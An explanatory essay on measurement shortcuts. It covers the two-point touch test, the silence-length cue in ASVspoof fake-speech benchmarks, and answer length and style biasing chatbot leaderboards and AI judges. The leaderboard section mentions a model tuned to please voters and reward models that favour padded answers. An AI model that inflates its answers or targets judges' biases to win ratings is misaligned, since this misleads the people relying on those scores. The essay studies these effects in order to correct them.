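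Researchers could keep the two-point test and report only 95% thresholds, but these are hard to measure. The curve is nearly flat there, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in millimetres. If the invented person's score is off by two percentage points in either direction, the 75% threshold falls between 1.9 and 2.2 mm, while the 95% threshold falls between 3.6 and 4.7 mm. In Tong and colleagues' simulated tests, repeated measurements of the 95% threshold always varied more than those of the 75% threshold, often considerably more.

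The 95% thresholds also varied from site to site with the spacing of receptive fields. The average correlation was 0.906 for 2PD and 0.915 for 2POD, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This supports the old test, which an earlier version of the same finding had helped to establish. Vallbo and Johansson showed in 1978, according to Tong, that two-point thresholds across the hand rose and fell with the size and density of receptive fields in the same people, which seemed to justify using the threshold as a stand-in for the nerve supply.

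But each of the correlations in the 2013 experiment is based on four sites, where the spacing ranges from 1.2 to 5 mm. Almost any measure that rises steadily from fingertip to forearm would correlate strongly with that spacing. Clinicians usually want to compare two people's fingertips, or one fingertip before and after treatment, and a correlation across body sites provides little evidence about either comparison. Tong and colleagues tried one comparison between people. Their laboratory had previously found that people with larger fingertips have higher grating thresholds, probably because their receptive fields are further apart. Neither 2PD nor 2POD showed this effect in the new sample, which was probably too small to detect it.

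There is better evidence that 2PD detects severe damage. After a severed nerve is repaired, the regrowing fibres often reach the wrong patches of skin. The patient may regain normal sensitivity to light touch, measured with fine nylon threads that bend at a known force, while the two-point threshold stays high, probably because the misrouted fibres scramble the spatial pattern. Tong and colleagues accept that it would be "an overly critical indictment" to say that the test carries no information about spatial acuity.

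The tools in many clinics also leave out the smallest gaps. One common tool is a plastic disc with pairs of metal spikes around the edge, the closest pair 2 mm apart. On a healthy fingertip, this excludes the gaps where the cue from suppression is strongest. It helps less with an injured finger. If a patient can't resolve two points 5 mm apart, the double touch may still excite more fibres than the single one, and the patient may be able to answer from that difference.

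### Checks against other measures

In 1994 Van Boven and Johnson published a study of patients recovering from jaw surgery that had injured but not cut the nerve to the lower lip. According to Tong and colleagues, two-point thresholds on the lip returned to normal much earlier than grating thresholds. Van Boven and Johnson argued that the two-point test had grossly overestimated the early recovery of spatial touch.

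The grating test is more trustworthy here because strength of touch gives little help with it. A partly healed nerve might well carry enough activity to distinguish a strong touch from a weak one before it can carry a clear spatial pattern. A patient with such a nerve would do well on 2PD and badly on gratings, as Van Boven and Johnson found. The disagreement between the tests wouldn't by itself show which one is wrong, because scores on a harder test would also take longer to return to normal.

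Tong and colleagues also cite *Revising two-point discrimination assessment in normal aging and in patients with polyneuropathies* (Nes, Faber and colleagues, 2008), which measured thresholds on the index fingers of 427 healthy people and 99 patients with mild polyneuropathy. This disease damages many nerves at once and is often caused by diabetes. The test flagged only 28% of the patients as abnormal. A version in which the examiner moves the points along the skin flagged 33%.

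A test that misses more than two-thirds of patients is a poor way to screen for mild disease. But the study doesn't show that non-target cues caused the misses. Some patients may have had normal spatial acuity in that finger, and healthy people's thresholds vary so much that a patient with a modest loss can still score within the normal range. A grating test on the same patients would help separate these explanations. Nes and colleagues still recommended the two-point instrument as part of a fuller examination.

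They also found that the patients' two-point thresholds correlated moderately, at 0.58, with a test of the lightest touch a person can feel, and they took this as support for the test's validity. The correlation does suggest that the threshold reflects the state of the nerves. It is weaker evidence that the threshold measures spatial acuity, since a person can detect a light touch without knowing anything about its shape.

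*Tactile Acuity Charts* compared the tests directly in 18 healthy young adults. Besides taking the 2PD and grating tests, everyone read two charts with a fingertip, much as patients read an optician's chart by eye. One chart was made of Braille-like dots and the other of raised rings with a gap. The average thresholds for 2PD and gratings were similar, but people's thresholds on the two tests were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02). Both charts correlated moderately with the gratings, at 0.47 and 0.49, and hardly at all with 2PD.

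With only 18 people, these numbers are imprecise, and the true correlation between 2PD and gratings could plausibly be as high as 0.45. Healthy young adults also differ little from one another, which tends to weaken any correlation, though the charts and gratings did correlate in the same group. The paper concludes cautiously that tactile resolution is "a complex entity" that researchers should ideally measure with several methods in parallel.

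The result matters for the best defence of the old test, which relies on the clinical version, with its single touches and cautious rule for answering "two". Tong and colleagues think this version leaks less than their paired one and may give the best data 2PD can provide. *Tactile Acuity Charts* used this method, with a machine to apply the needles and an instruction to call doubtful touches "one". People followed the instruction, answering "two" to a single needle only 5% of the time.

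That is a good sign, but it isn't a zero-signal run. A single needle has no second needle beside it to suppress the response, so we can't tell from the 5% how people would answer if two needles touched with no gap.

The cautious rule also allows response bias, because people differ in how sure they need to be before they say "two". The usual correction is a score that combines correct and false "two" answers, and this score agreed closely with the thresholds. But when almost nobody gives a false "two", the score depends mainly on how often people say "two" to real pairs, as the threshold does. It therefore can't distinguish a cautious person from one with poor acuity. Differences in caution could partly explain why 2PD failed to match the gratings, although the experiment doesn't test this.

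### Agreement between examiners

Clinical papers often defend the two-point test by showing that it is *reliable*, meaning that repeated measurements of the same person agree. This doesn't show that the test is *valid*, because if a patient can tell two points from one by the strength of the touch, they can do it for every examiner, and all the examiners will record the same misleading threshold.

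*Reliability of two point discrimination measurements* reports that two examiners who tested 30 patients with nerve injuries got results within 1 mm of each other in 86.8% of measurements with still points. Wolny, Fernández-de-las Peñas and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of Ulnar Nerve Sensation Tests in Patients with Cubital Tunnel Syndrome*, tested 21 patients whose ulnar nerve was trapped at the elbow and 30 healthy people. The intraclass correlation between two experienced examiners was at least 0.81. This measure approaches 1 when differences between people are large compared with disagreements between measurements of the same person. Wolny and colleagues concluded that clinicians can use the test for diagnosis and to monitor treatment.

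Their results support the claim that two trained people will get similar numbers, but they can't show that the numbers reflect spatial acuity, because the study had no independent measure of it. The procedure may even have added a cue. The examiners let the disc rest on the skin under its own weight to keep the force constant, which makes the test more consistent. But a single spike then carries the whole weight, while each of two spikes carries about half, so a single point presses harder.

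A test still needs to be reliable, and 2PD isn't always. Wolny and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reliability was 0.85 for experienced examiners but only 0.5 for inexperienced ones. When their own examiner repeated single measurements a week later, reliability ranged from 0.56 to 0.95.

The grating test is not clearly more repeatable than 2PD. In *Tactile Acuity Charts*, the correlation between two sessions a week apart was 0.61 for 2PD and 0.65 for gratings, but individual thresholds shifted by more millimetres with gratings. Repeatability alone would therefore give a clinic little reason to buy the grating domes.

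### Why the caliper stayed

Criticism of the test has also come from within hand surgery. Lundborg and Rosén (2004) asked in the subtitle of *The two-point discrimination test* whether it was time for a reappraisal. According to Wolny and colleagues, Lundborg and Rosén stressed that the most widely used test of sensation after nerve repair still had no standard procedure. According to Tong and colleagues, they also said the test was popular because clinicians had no rigorous alternative that was equally convenient.

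The test's users still cite convenience most often. *Two-point discrimination test*, a post by three physiotherapy researchers for the International Association for the Study of Pain, notes that the test seems simple and quick and needs only a caliper from a hardware shop. The researchers want to keep the test and standardize it, having found that about 16 of 19 protocols for patients with low back pain differed. A standard protocol would make results easier to compare, but the cue would remain if patients still had to choose between one point and two.

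Recent papers show that criticism of the test can spread without changing practice. Fujisaki and colleagues note in their 2026 study that one point and two may differ in perceived pressure even when the examiner applies the same force, and that this may affect the results. They then establish normal values for the test. They cite Tong and colleagues only to support the statement that 2PD is widely used to assess tactile acuity. *A Novel Tactile Function Assessment Using a Miniature Tactile Stimulator* (2023) calls 2PD the most widely used test of its kind and says in the next sentence that it tends to give inconsistent results because it can't control non-spatial cues.

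Other researchers use the threshold as a routine measure. In *Beyond Hamstring Shortness*, Özel, Şeşen and Akıncı (2026) tested 70 young adults to see whether people with more flexible hamstrings also have better balance and sensation. They measured "tactile acuity" with two-point discrimination at the fingertip, and supported the choice by citing a published agreement between examiners of 0.99. They found no relationship between flexibility and two-point thresholds. There may well be no relationship, but a test contaminated by other cues could also hide a weak one.

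Some laboratories have kept 2PD but control it more strictly. *Layer-specific changes in sensory cortex across the lifespan in mice and humans* (2025) describes a fully automatic device that lowers two pins onto the fingertip together and adjusts how far they move to suit each person's sensitivity. Participants are told to answer "two" only when certain. This method controls the timing of contact and reduces guessing, but it requires the equipment that clinicians wanted to avoid.

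Another, more principled defence is that a surgeon may not need a pure measure of spatial acuity. The Swedish hand surgeon Erik Moberg defended the test on these grounds in *Two-point discrimination test. A valuable part of hand surgical rehabilitation* (1990). He held that a threshold under 10 mm on the finger pad shows that a patient has the sensation needed for precise grips. If that is right, the number is useful for planning treatment whatever cues produce it. But a surgeon who uses the test this way should check it against what patients can do with their hands rather than against receptor spacing.

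2POD needs the same tool as the old test, so cost can't explain why it didn't take over. Tong and colleagues used a type of digital caliper that sells for $20 to $100. Time is a more likely obstacle. They suggest 10 or 20 paired trials at each of several gaps, so even five gaps with 10 trials each would take 100 touches on one patch of skin. By contrast, the examiners in Wolny and colleagues' study accepted a gap after three correct answers in a row. A shorter version of 2POD, with one touch per trial, would halve the number of touches, but a patient could then favour one answer when unsure. A clinic that switched would also need new normal values and could no longer compare its patients directly with decades of older results.

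Tong and colleagues recommended that clinics and researchers replace 2PD with 2POD. They also asked for more studies to validate the new test by checking whether examiners agree, whether results hold up on retesting, and how its thresholds compare with those from gratings in healthy people and in patients. Other researchers have since used the task. *Sensorimotor performance after high-definition transcranial direct current stimulation over the primary somatosensory or motor cortices in men versus women* (2022) used it to look for effects of weak electrical stimulation of the brain. The examiners pressed two prongs, set 5, 4, 3 and then 2 mm apart, onto the index and little fingers and asked whether the prongs ran across the finger or down it. They recorded the average share of correct answers and did not include a trial with the prongs together.

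## Fake-speech detectors that measured the length of silence

In the two-point touch test, a caliper tip that lands late can reveal a second point. In ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in telling recorded human speech from synthetic speech, a few tenths of a second of silence similarly revealed whether a clip was human or synthetic. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which checks a caller's identity by voice, and a spoof is a fake that could fool it. The series began in 2015. Entrants receive short, correctly labeled clips to train a detector, then submit its scores for clips whose labels they can't see.

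Much of the research uses the 2019 edition. Its main part has 25,380 training clips and 71,237 test clips, according to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026). The training fakes come from six synthesis systems and the test fakes from thirteen, most of which are absent from the training data. Some of the systems generate speech from text. Others do voice conversion, which alters a recording of one person to sound like another.

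About nine in ten test clips are fake, so a detector that called everything fake would be right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore report the *equal error rate*. A detector scores how fake each clip seems and labels those above a threshold as fake. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more real clips. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real clips rejected equals the share of fakes accepted. Random guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. At 15%, a detector would reject about 1,100 of the 7,355 real test clips and accept about 9,600 of the 63,882 fakes.

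### A detector with no speech to analyse

While training detectors on this dataset, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, 2021) noticed that the real clips had much longer silences at the start and end than many of the fakes. To test how well silence could distinguish the two, they trained a small neural network only on the length of each clip's opening silence in seconds. Its equal error rate on the test clips was 15.1%. They also report this as 85% accuracy, since at that threshold the network correctly classifies about 85% of the real clips and 85% of the fakes.

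This is a *cue-only baseline*, the score of a simple predictor that uses only the suspected non-target cue. It shows that detectors could have used the cue. To find out whether ordinary detectors did, Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from both ends of the clips and retrained the detectors. They tested RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge, and three networks based on published designs.

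| Detector | Equal error rate with silence | Equal error rate after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |

Without the silence, none of the four detectors beat the network given only the length of the silence. Elabid and Arar point out that it is unclear whether RawNet2's test clips were trimmed as well as its training clips. When Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on untrimmed clips and trimmed only the test clips, its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

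These results don't show that the detectors had learned only about silence. After trimming, the CNN's error was just 0.7% on the dataset's development set, whose fakes come from the same six systems as the training fakes. It could evidently recognize fakes from familiar systems without the silence, but was less accurate on fakes from unfamiliar ones. Trimming also removes whatever the silence contains, such as faint room noise, so the rise in error can't be attributed to length alone.

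Newer detectors can lose less accuracy when the silence is trimmed. Elabid and Arar used WavLM, a large model that had already learned general features of speech from 960 hours of recordings, and trained only a small classifier on top of one of its twelve layers. Trimming only the test clips raised the error by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the layer. In one version using the fourth layer, the error rose from 1.5% to 7.8%, and retraining on trimmed clips brought it down to 6.0%. That is four times the original error but still far better than guessing, so the detector had some ability to recognize fake speech without the silence, though less than its score on the untrimmed benchmark implied.

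### How the silence got there

The real clips come from recordings of about 100 people reading aloud in a sound-deadened room. Each recording starts before the reader speaks and stops afterwards, which leaves silence at each end.

Text-to-speech systems usually leave little or no silence before the first word, because the text has no symbol for it. Developers also tend to trim silence from the training recordings, since silences of arbitrary length make training harder. In the test set, Elabid and Arar measured a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds for real clips and 0.05 seconds for fakes.

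Voice conversion starts from a real recording and keeps its silences. In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) scored each test clip by the share of it that was silent. The equal error rate was between 0.2% and 7.9% for each of the ten systems they class as text-to-speech, but 46% to 47% for the three voice conversion systems, which is close to guessing.

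This could happen without anyone intending it. The people who supplied the fakes followed normal practice in speech synthesis, and the organizers labelled every clip correctly. The entrants trained their networks to make fewer mistakes, which reinforces any difference that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to how synthetic speech sounds. Entrants didn't need to measure silence themselves. When Müller and colleagues gave their detectors the length of the silence as an extra input, the scores did not improve, presumably because the networks could already extract it. Elabid and Arar could predict the opening silence about equally well from every WavLM layer they probed, although nobody had trained WavLM to detect fakes.

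### Trimmed tests and new recordings

Other researchers had raised similar concerns, and the organizers built a check into the 2021 challenge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *ASVspoof 2021* that the test data included a subset from which they had removed the stretches without speech. Entrants didn't know about this subset, and it didn't affect the rankings. The ten best systems did substantially worse on it, especially with text-to-speech fakes.

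One task in the same challenge mixed clips from the 2019 source with clips from two older voice conversion contests. The best entry had an error of 15.6% overall, but it handled unfamiliar fakes much better than unfamiliar real speech. Its error was only 0.6% when the real clips came from the 2019 source and the fakes from the other contests, but rose to 23.4% when the real clips came from the 2018 contest.

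Silence plausibly explains part of the gap. Liu and colleagues found that the share of silence in a clip could separate real 2019 clips from real 2018 contest clips with an error of only 11.9%. A detector that had learned the silence patterns of one recording room could easily misclassify other genuine recordings as fake. Microphones and speakers also differed, so silence may not explain the whole gap.

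Researchers began to commonly test detectors on datasets not used in training. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) introduced In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. Error rates on it were typically 200 to 1,000 percent higher than on ASVspoof 2019, and many detectors did no better than guessing. Adding the ASVspoof test clips, which covered more synthesis systems, to the training data did not help.

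The silence cue is reversed in this collection. Elabid and Arar measured a median opening silence of zero for the real clips and 0.24 seconds for the fakes. Their silence-only classifier, trained on ASVspoof, had error rates of 49% to 58%, which is about chance or worse.

The organizers went further in the next edition. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes test clips with no silence at either end, drawn from volunteers' recordings on many devices, and fakes tuned to fool detectors. RawNet2 had an error of 36.0%, but so much had changed at once that nobody can say how much of this was due to the missing silence. The best entry restricted to the official training data reached 8.6%, and the best one that could also use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.6%. These scores are much better evidence of skill than a similar score from 2019, because detectors could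 no longer achieve them by measuring the length of the silence at either end.

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) found that the training clips of ASVspoof 5 still have the uneven silences that the organizers removed from the test clips. Adding these training clips to the 2019 training data made the imbalance larger. Rubio and colleagues also added four seconds of silence or noise to the fakes in the 2019 test set. The error score of one version of their detector rose from a very low starting point to between 45 and 67 times its original value. The score of another version, which started much higher, rose to at most 2.4 times its original value.

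Results on new recordings are still mixed. *XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues, 2025) used different speakers, synthesis methods and sources of real audio for training and testing. Detectors that were close to 100% accurate on familiar material sometimes fell to chance. *EchoFake* (2025), which adds recordings replayed through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, reports an average equal error rate of 48% for three baseline detectors on its hardest test. But Elabid and Arar cite a detector with an error of 4.9% on In-the-Wild. Its developers used a larger pretrained model, varied the training audio artificially and trimmed the silence before training.

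A detector can fail on new recordings even if it never used a shortcut. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that any detector trained on a finite set of recordings will meet conditions that those recordings don't cover, and that real and synthetic speech will overlap more as synthesis improves. Rubio and colleagues also distinguish a shortcut from an ordinary change of conditions, such as a phone line that degrades every clip. Cross-dataset testing shows that a detector's score drops on other recordings, and trimming or padding the clips helps to identify the cause.

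The reverse mistake is also possible, since two datasets can share a flaw. Müller and colleagues tested their silence-only network on two 2021 speech tasks, which reused much of the 2019 material, and its error rates were just 17% and 20%. A detector could therefore have appeared to generalize from one year to the next by using silence alone.

### Could silence be a real trace of synthesis?

Someone could argue that silence is a legitimate cue for detectors to use, because synthetic speech does have odd silences and a forensic expert would be foolish to ignore them.

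Müller and colleagues accept part of this, since recorded silence contains background noise and traces of the microphone that a synthesis system is unlikely to imitate perfectly. They object only to the uneven length of the silences. To test whether silence offers other cues, Zhang and colleagues masked all the speech and left the silences in place, which resembles a zero-signal run. If only the speech mattered, the error should have been near 50%, but one detector's error was 6.2%. On voice conversion, its errors were 6% to 20%, far lower than with the share of silence alone, so the sound within the pauses must have helped. Real pauses contain breaths, swallows and the small noise of lips meeting, which some of the conversion systems failed to reproduce.

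Zhang and colleagues also say that length might be a genuine trace of synthesis, because people have to breathe and text-to-speech systems of the time were poor at placing natural pauses. They found shorter silences in fakes from some other datasets, but not all. The most telling exception is the text-to-speech system Tacotron 2. In ASVspoof 2019, the share of silence in a recording identified fakes from two systems built on Tacotron 2 with an error of about 0.4%. In another dataset, Tacotron 2 speech had about as much silence as real speech. This difference suggests that the cue came from the way people prepared the audio.

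Whether the length of silence counts as evidence of skill therefore depends on what someone claims the detector can do. It is a good method for sorting more clips from the same source, but it isn't evidence that the detector can recognize fake speech in general if it depends on how one group of people cut their files. A forger can also easily defeat it by pasting a second of recorded silence onto the front of a clip.

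Trimming the silence is the simplest control, but it is imperfect. After Elabid and Arar trimmed the clips at their usual setting, a classifier using only the remaining silence still had an error of 33% to 36%, well below the error rate expected by chance. Stricter settings risk cutting into quiet speech, and the strictest removed more than half of a typical real clip. Trimming also removes breaths and room noise, which might be legitimate evidence. Müller and colleagues suggest instead adding clips until real and fake speech have the same range of silence lengths. That would be a cue-matched control, and a detector could still use what the silence contains.

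## Chat leaderboards on which longer answers win

When people or AI models judge chatbots, the length of an answer can act as a non-target cue, much as the strength of a touch does in the two-point test. A judge who can't easily check the facts in two answers may favour the one with more in it. Unlike the strength of a touch, which is no evidence of spatial acuity, length is sometimes relevant, because a longer answer can be better by covering more.

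Chatbots need judges because many requests, such as a letter to a landlord, have no single correct answer. The best-known public contest began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

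The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A computer finds the model ratings that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests.

AlpacaEval uses an AI model as the judge, which is much cheaper than using human judges. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

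### One model, three scores

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested the baseline model against its own standard answers. Its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to "answer with as much detail as possible", and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible without omitting anything necessary, although its abilities hadn't changed. Claude 2.1 normally scored just under 16%, about the same as an older version of GPT-4, but reached 24.4% when told to be detailed.

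Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length helps mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. When they pasted each of GPT-4's answers three times in a row, which tripled the length and added no information, the win rate fell below 50%. Answers that contained more information won more often. The brief answers in the AlpacaEval experiment may therefore have lost partly because they left out things that a reader would want.

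Judging models also differ in how they treat padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer had extra filler. Three preferred the padded answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, each chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

People also prefer longer answers. In Hu and colleagues' study, GPT-4's concise answers won 10.8% of human votes against its standard answers, and its detailed ones won 61.6%. The figures were similar with GPT-4 as judge, at 16.0% and 65.8%. However, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that people and judging models gave different weight to length and bold text in Chatbot Arena answers.

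This preference can also shape the chatbots. Developers often train them with *reward models*, which predict how much people will like an answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models learned to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tried scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest, its normal ones next and its concise ones lowest. A chatbot trained to raise such a score is likely to become wordier. Some developers also tune a model specifically to please voters, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4, according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

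### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. The second is the effect of length, where d is how much longer the tested model's answer is, s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of these differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. Because tanh levels off, each additional stretch of text counts for less. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. The difficulty γ_x comes from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard,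 and the other values are fitted separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change the old scores.

They then set d to zero, which removes the length term, and used the remaining terms to predict the judge's preference on every instruction. The average of these predictions is the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wordy model has a strength term of −0.4, an instruction term of +0.1 on one instruction, and a φ of 1. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so its length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The three terms add up to 0.46, which gives a 61% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers the sum to −0.3 and the chance to 43%. If the answer had been two standard deviations longer, the chance with the length term included would have been only slightly higher, at 66%.

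With length control, the baseline model scored 41.9% for concise answers, 50.0% for standard ones and 51.6% for detailed ones, a much narrower range than before. Length control also moved one version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, up 20 places on the leaderboard.

AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Its importance also depends on how good a criterion test the Arena is. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its voters may respond to surface features. The higher correlation means AlpacaEval became better at predicting those votes, even if they partly reflect such features.

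### Style control in the Arena

In August 2024, the Arena's researchers applied the same idea to human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)

Each z compares the two answers on one feature, either length in tokens (words or pieces of words) or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two values by their sum, so a 20-token difference gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The regression estimates the weights w and the strengths β together. The style-controlled leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, as if their answers had been equally long and equally formatted.

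Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the votes. This modest advantage was enough to affect the rankings. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Arena has used the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

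### Cues left in and quality taken out

A regression can adjust only for the cues included in it. In 2025 Arena added emoji and emotional tone to its regression. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

More cues appeared when Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each cue to its regression. In August 2025 Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for answers based on web searches, because style affected those votes differently from votes on other tasks.

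Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, identified varied vocabulary as another possible cue in about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They measured it as the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words. An answer one standard deviation higher on this measure had 16.8% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote it and for other features of style. The figures were 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. Voters may like varied vocabulary for its own sake, or it may be a sign of a more specific and useful answer.

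The same doubt applies to length. Suppose someone asks for a drug's side effects, and one answer lists all five while the other lists two. The voter rightly prefers the first, which is also longer. After many such votes, the regression will attribute to length some of the preference that was due to completeness, and style control will then lower the better model's score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they hope to run randomized trials.

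On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. This looks like a successful correction to someone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the stronger model. For independent evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability that doesn't use arena votes. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. The first drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that adjustment brought the ranking closer to ability. The comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, and a model can do well on technical benchmarks without being good at explaining things to people.

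### Matching the lengths instead

Hu and colleagues built a cue-matched control called AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and compared each tested answer with a reference from the same band. They then tested GPT-4 with three instructions, using both human and GPT-4 judges.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human votes, lengths not matched | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, lengths matched | GPT-4 as judge, lengths matched |
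|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues criticize the length-controlled win rate because it differs from the unmatched human votes by as much as 24 percentage points. That comparison is a little unfair, since the adjustment is meant to predict the result if the lengths were equal. Compared with the matched human votes, it is off by about 6, 2 and 10 points. The largest error is the kind the drug example leads us to expect. People still preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers when the references were of similar length, but the adjusted win rate showed them as no better than the baseline.

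GPT-4's judgments of the matched answers were within about one point of the human votes. Matching is a rough control, because a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same length band. It doesn't control for formatting, and telling a model to write to a set length may make the answer worse. It also measures something slightly different from the adjustment, because it changes the length of the reference, while the adjustment estimates the result if the tested answer were as long as the baseline's.

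Matching answers by length can also help show how much of an improvement comes from longer answers. Hu and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 before and after training on human preferences. The training made its answers about 45% longer and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. With references matched for length, the gain was 7.0 points, so most of it did not depend on the extra length.

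*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) used a similar control on models that judge answers about images. In the original test, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, so a judge that always picked it would have scored 68%. The judging models scored above 65%. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of them, the scores fell to just above chance.

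### Length in the newest votes

Length still predicts votes on recent models. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each had six days in autumn 2026 to train the same base model into a chat assistant, and people then compared the results. Huang and colleagues found that the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, so a cue-only baseline that just counted words would have agreed with the voters that often. The longer answer won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

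Style control reduced the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the ten models from 365 points to 208, but the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. Either the adjustment missed some of the effect of length, or the models that wrote more were also better.

A second round offers some evidence for the latter. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come last in the first round. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model, the reference in both rounds, to 35 below. Many of its earlier answers had probably been too short to be useful. Another model gained 98 points with almost no change in answer length, and the one trained by GPT-6 Astra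 kept its place even though its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305.

The choice of rating also affects which model comes first. In the second round, NVIDIA's version led the Astra-trained model by 93 points before style control and trailed it by 7 afterwards, which is effectively a tie. The estimated weight of length rose from 0.17 in the first round to 0.39 in the second, although both estimates are imprecise. A correction estimated from one set of votes may therefore be wrong for the next.

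Automated benchmarks can share the voters' preferences. WildBench, on which an AI model judges chat answers, ranked the ten models almost exactly as the voters did before style control, with a correlation of 0.95. WildBench may measure chat quality well, but a shared preference for longer answers would also produce this agreement, much as a detector that used only silence did well on two editions of ASVspoof. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

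Arena now supplements votes with Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, which counts events such as file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval when people use AI agents for real work. These measures can also have validity problems. One of them, steerability, originally recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time earned nothing. In September, Arena changed the scoring to give credit for getting things right without a correction.

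## Image benchmarks answered without the image

To create a zero-signal run of an image-understanding benchmark, a researcher only has to leave out the picture. Models have scored well above chance on such runs for about a decade, at first by learning which answers were common and later by also using general knowledge.

### Common answers and paired photographs

The VQA (visual question answering) dataset has about 204,000 photographs, with questions written by crowd workers. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that many answers could be predicted from the first words of the question. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". A model that always answered "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" would score 87% on them. The workers could see the photograph as they wrote,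 so they rarely asked about objects that weren't in it.

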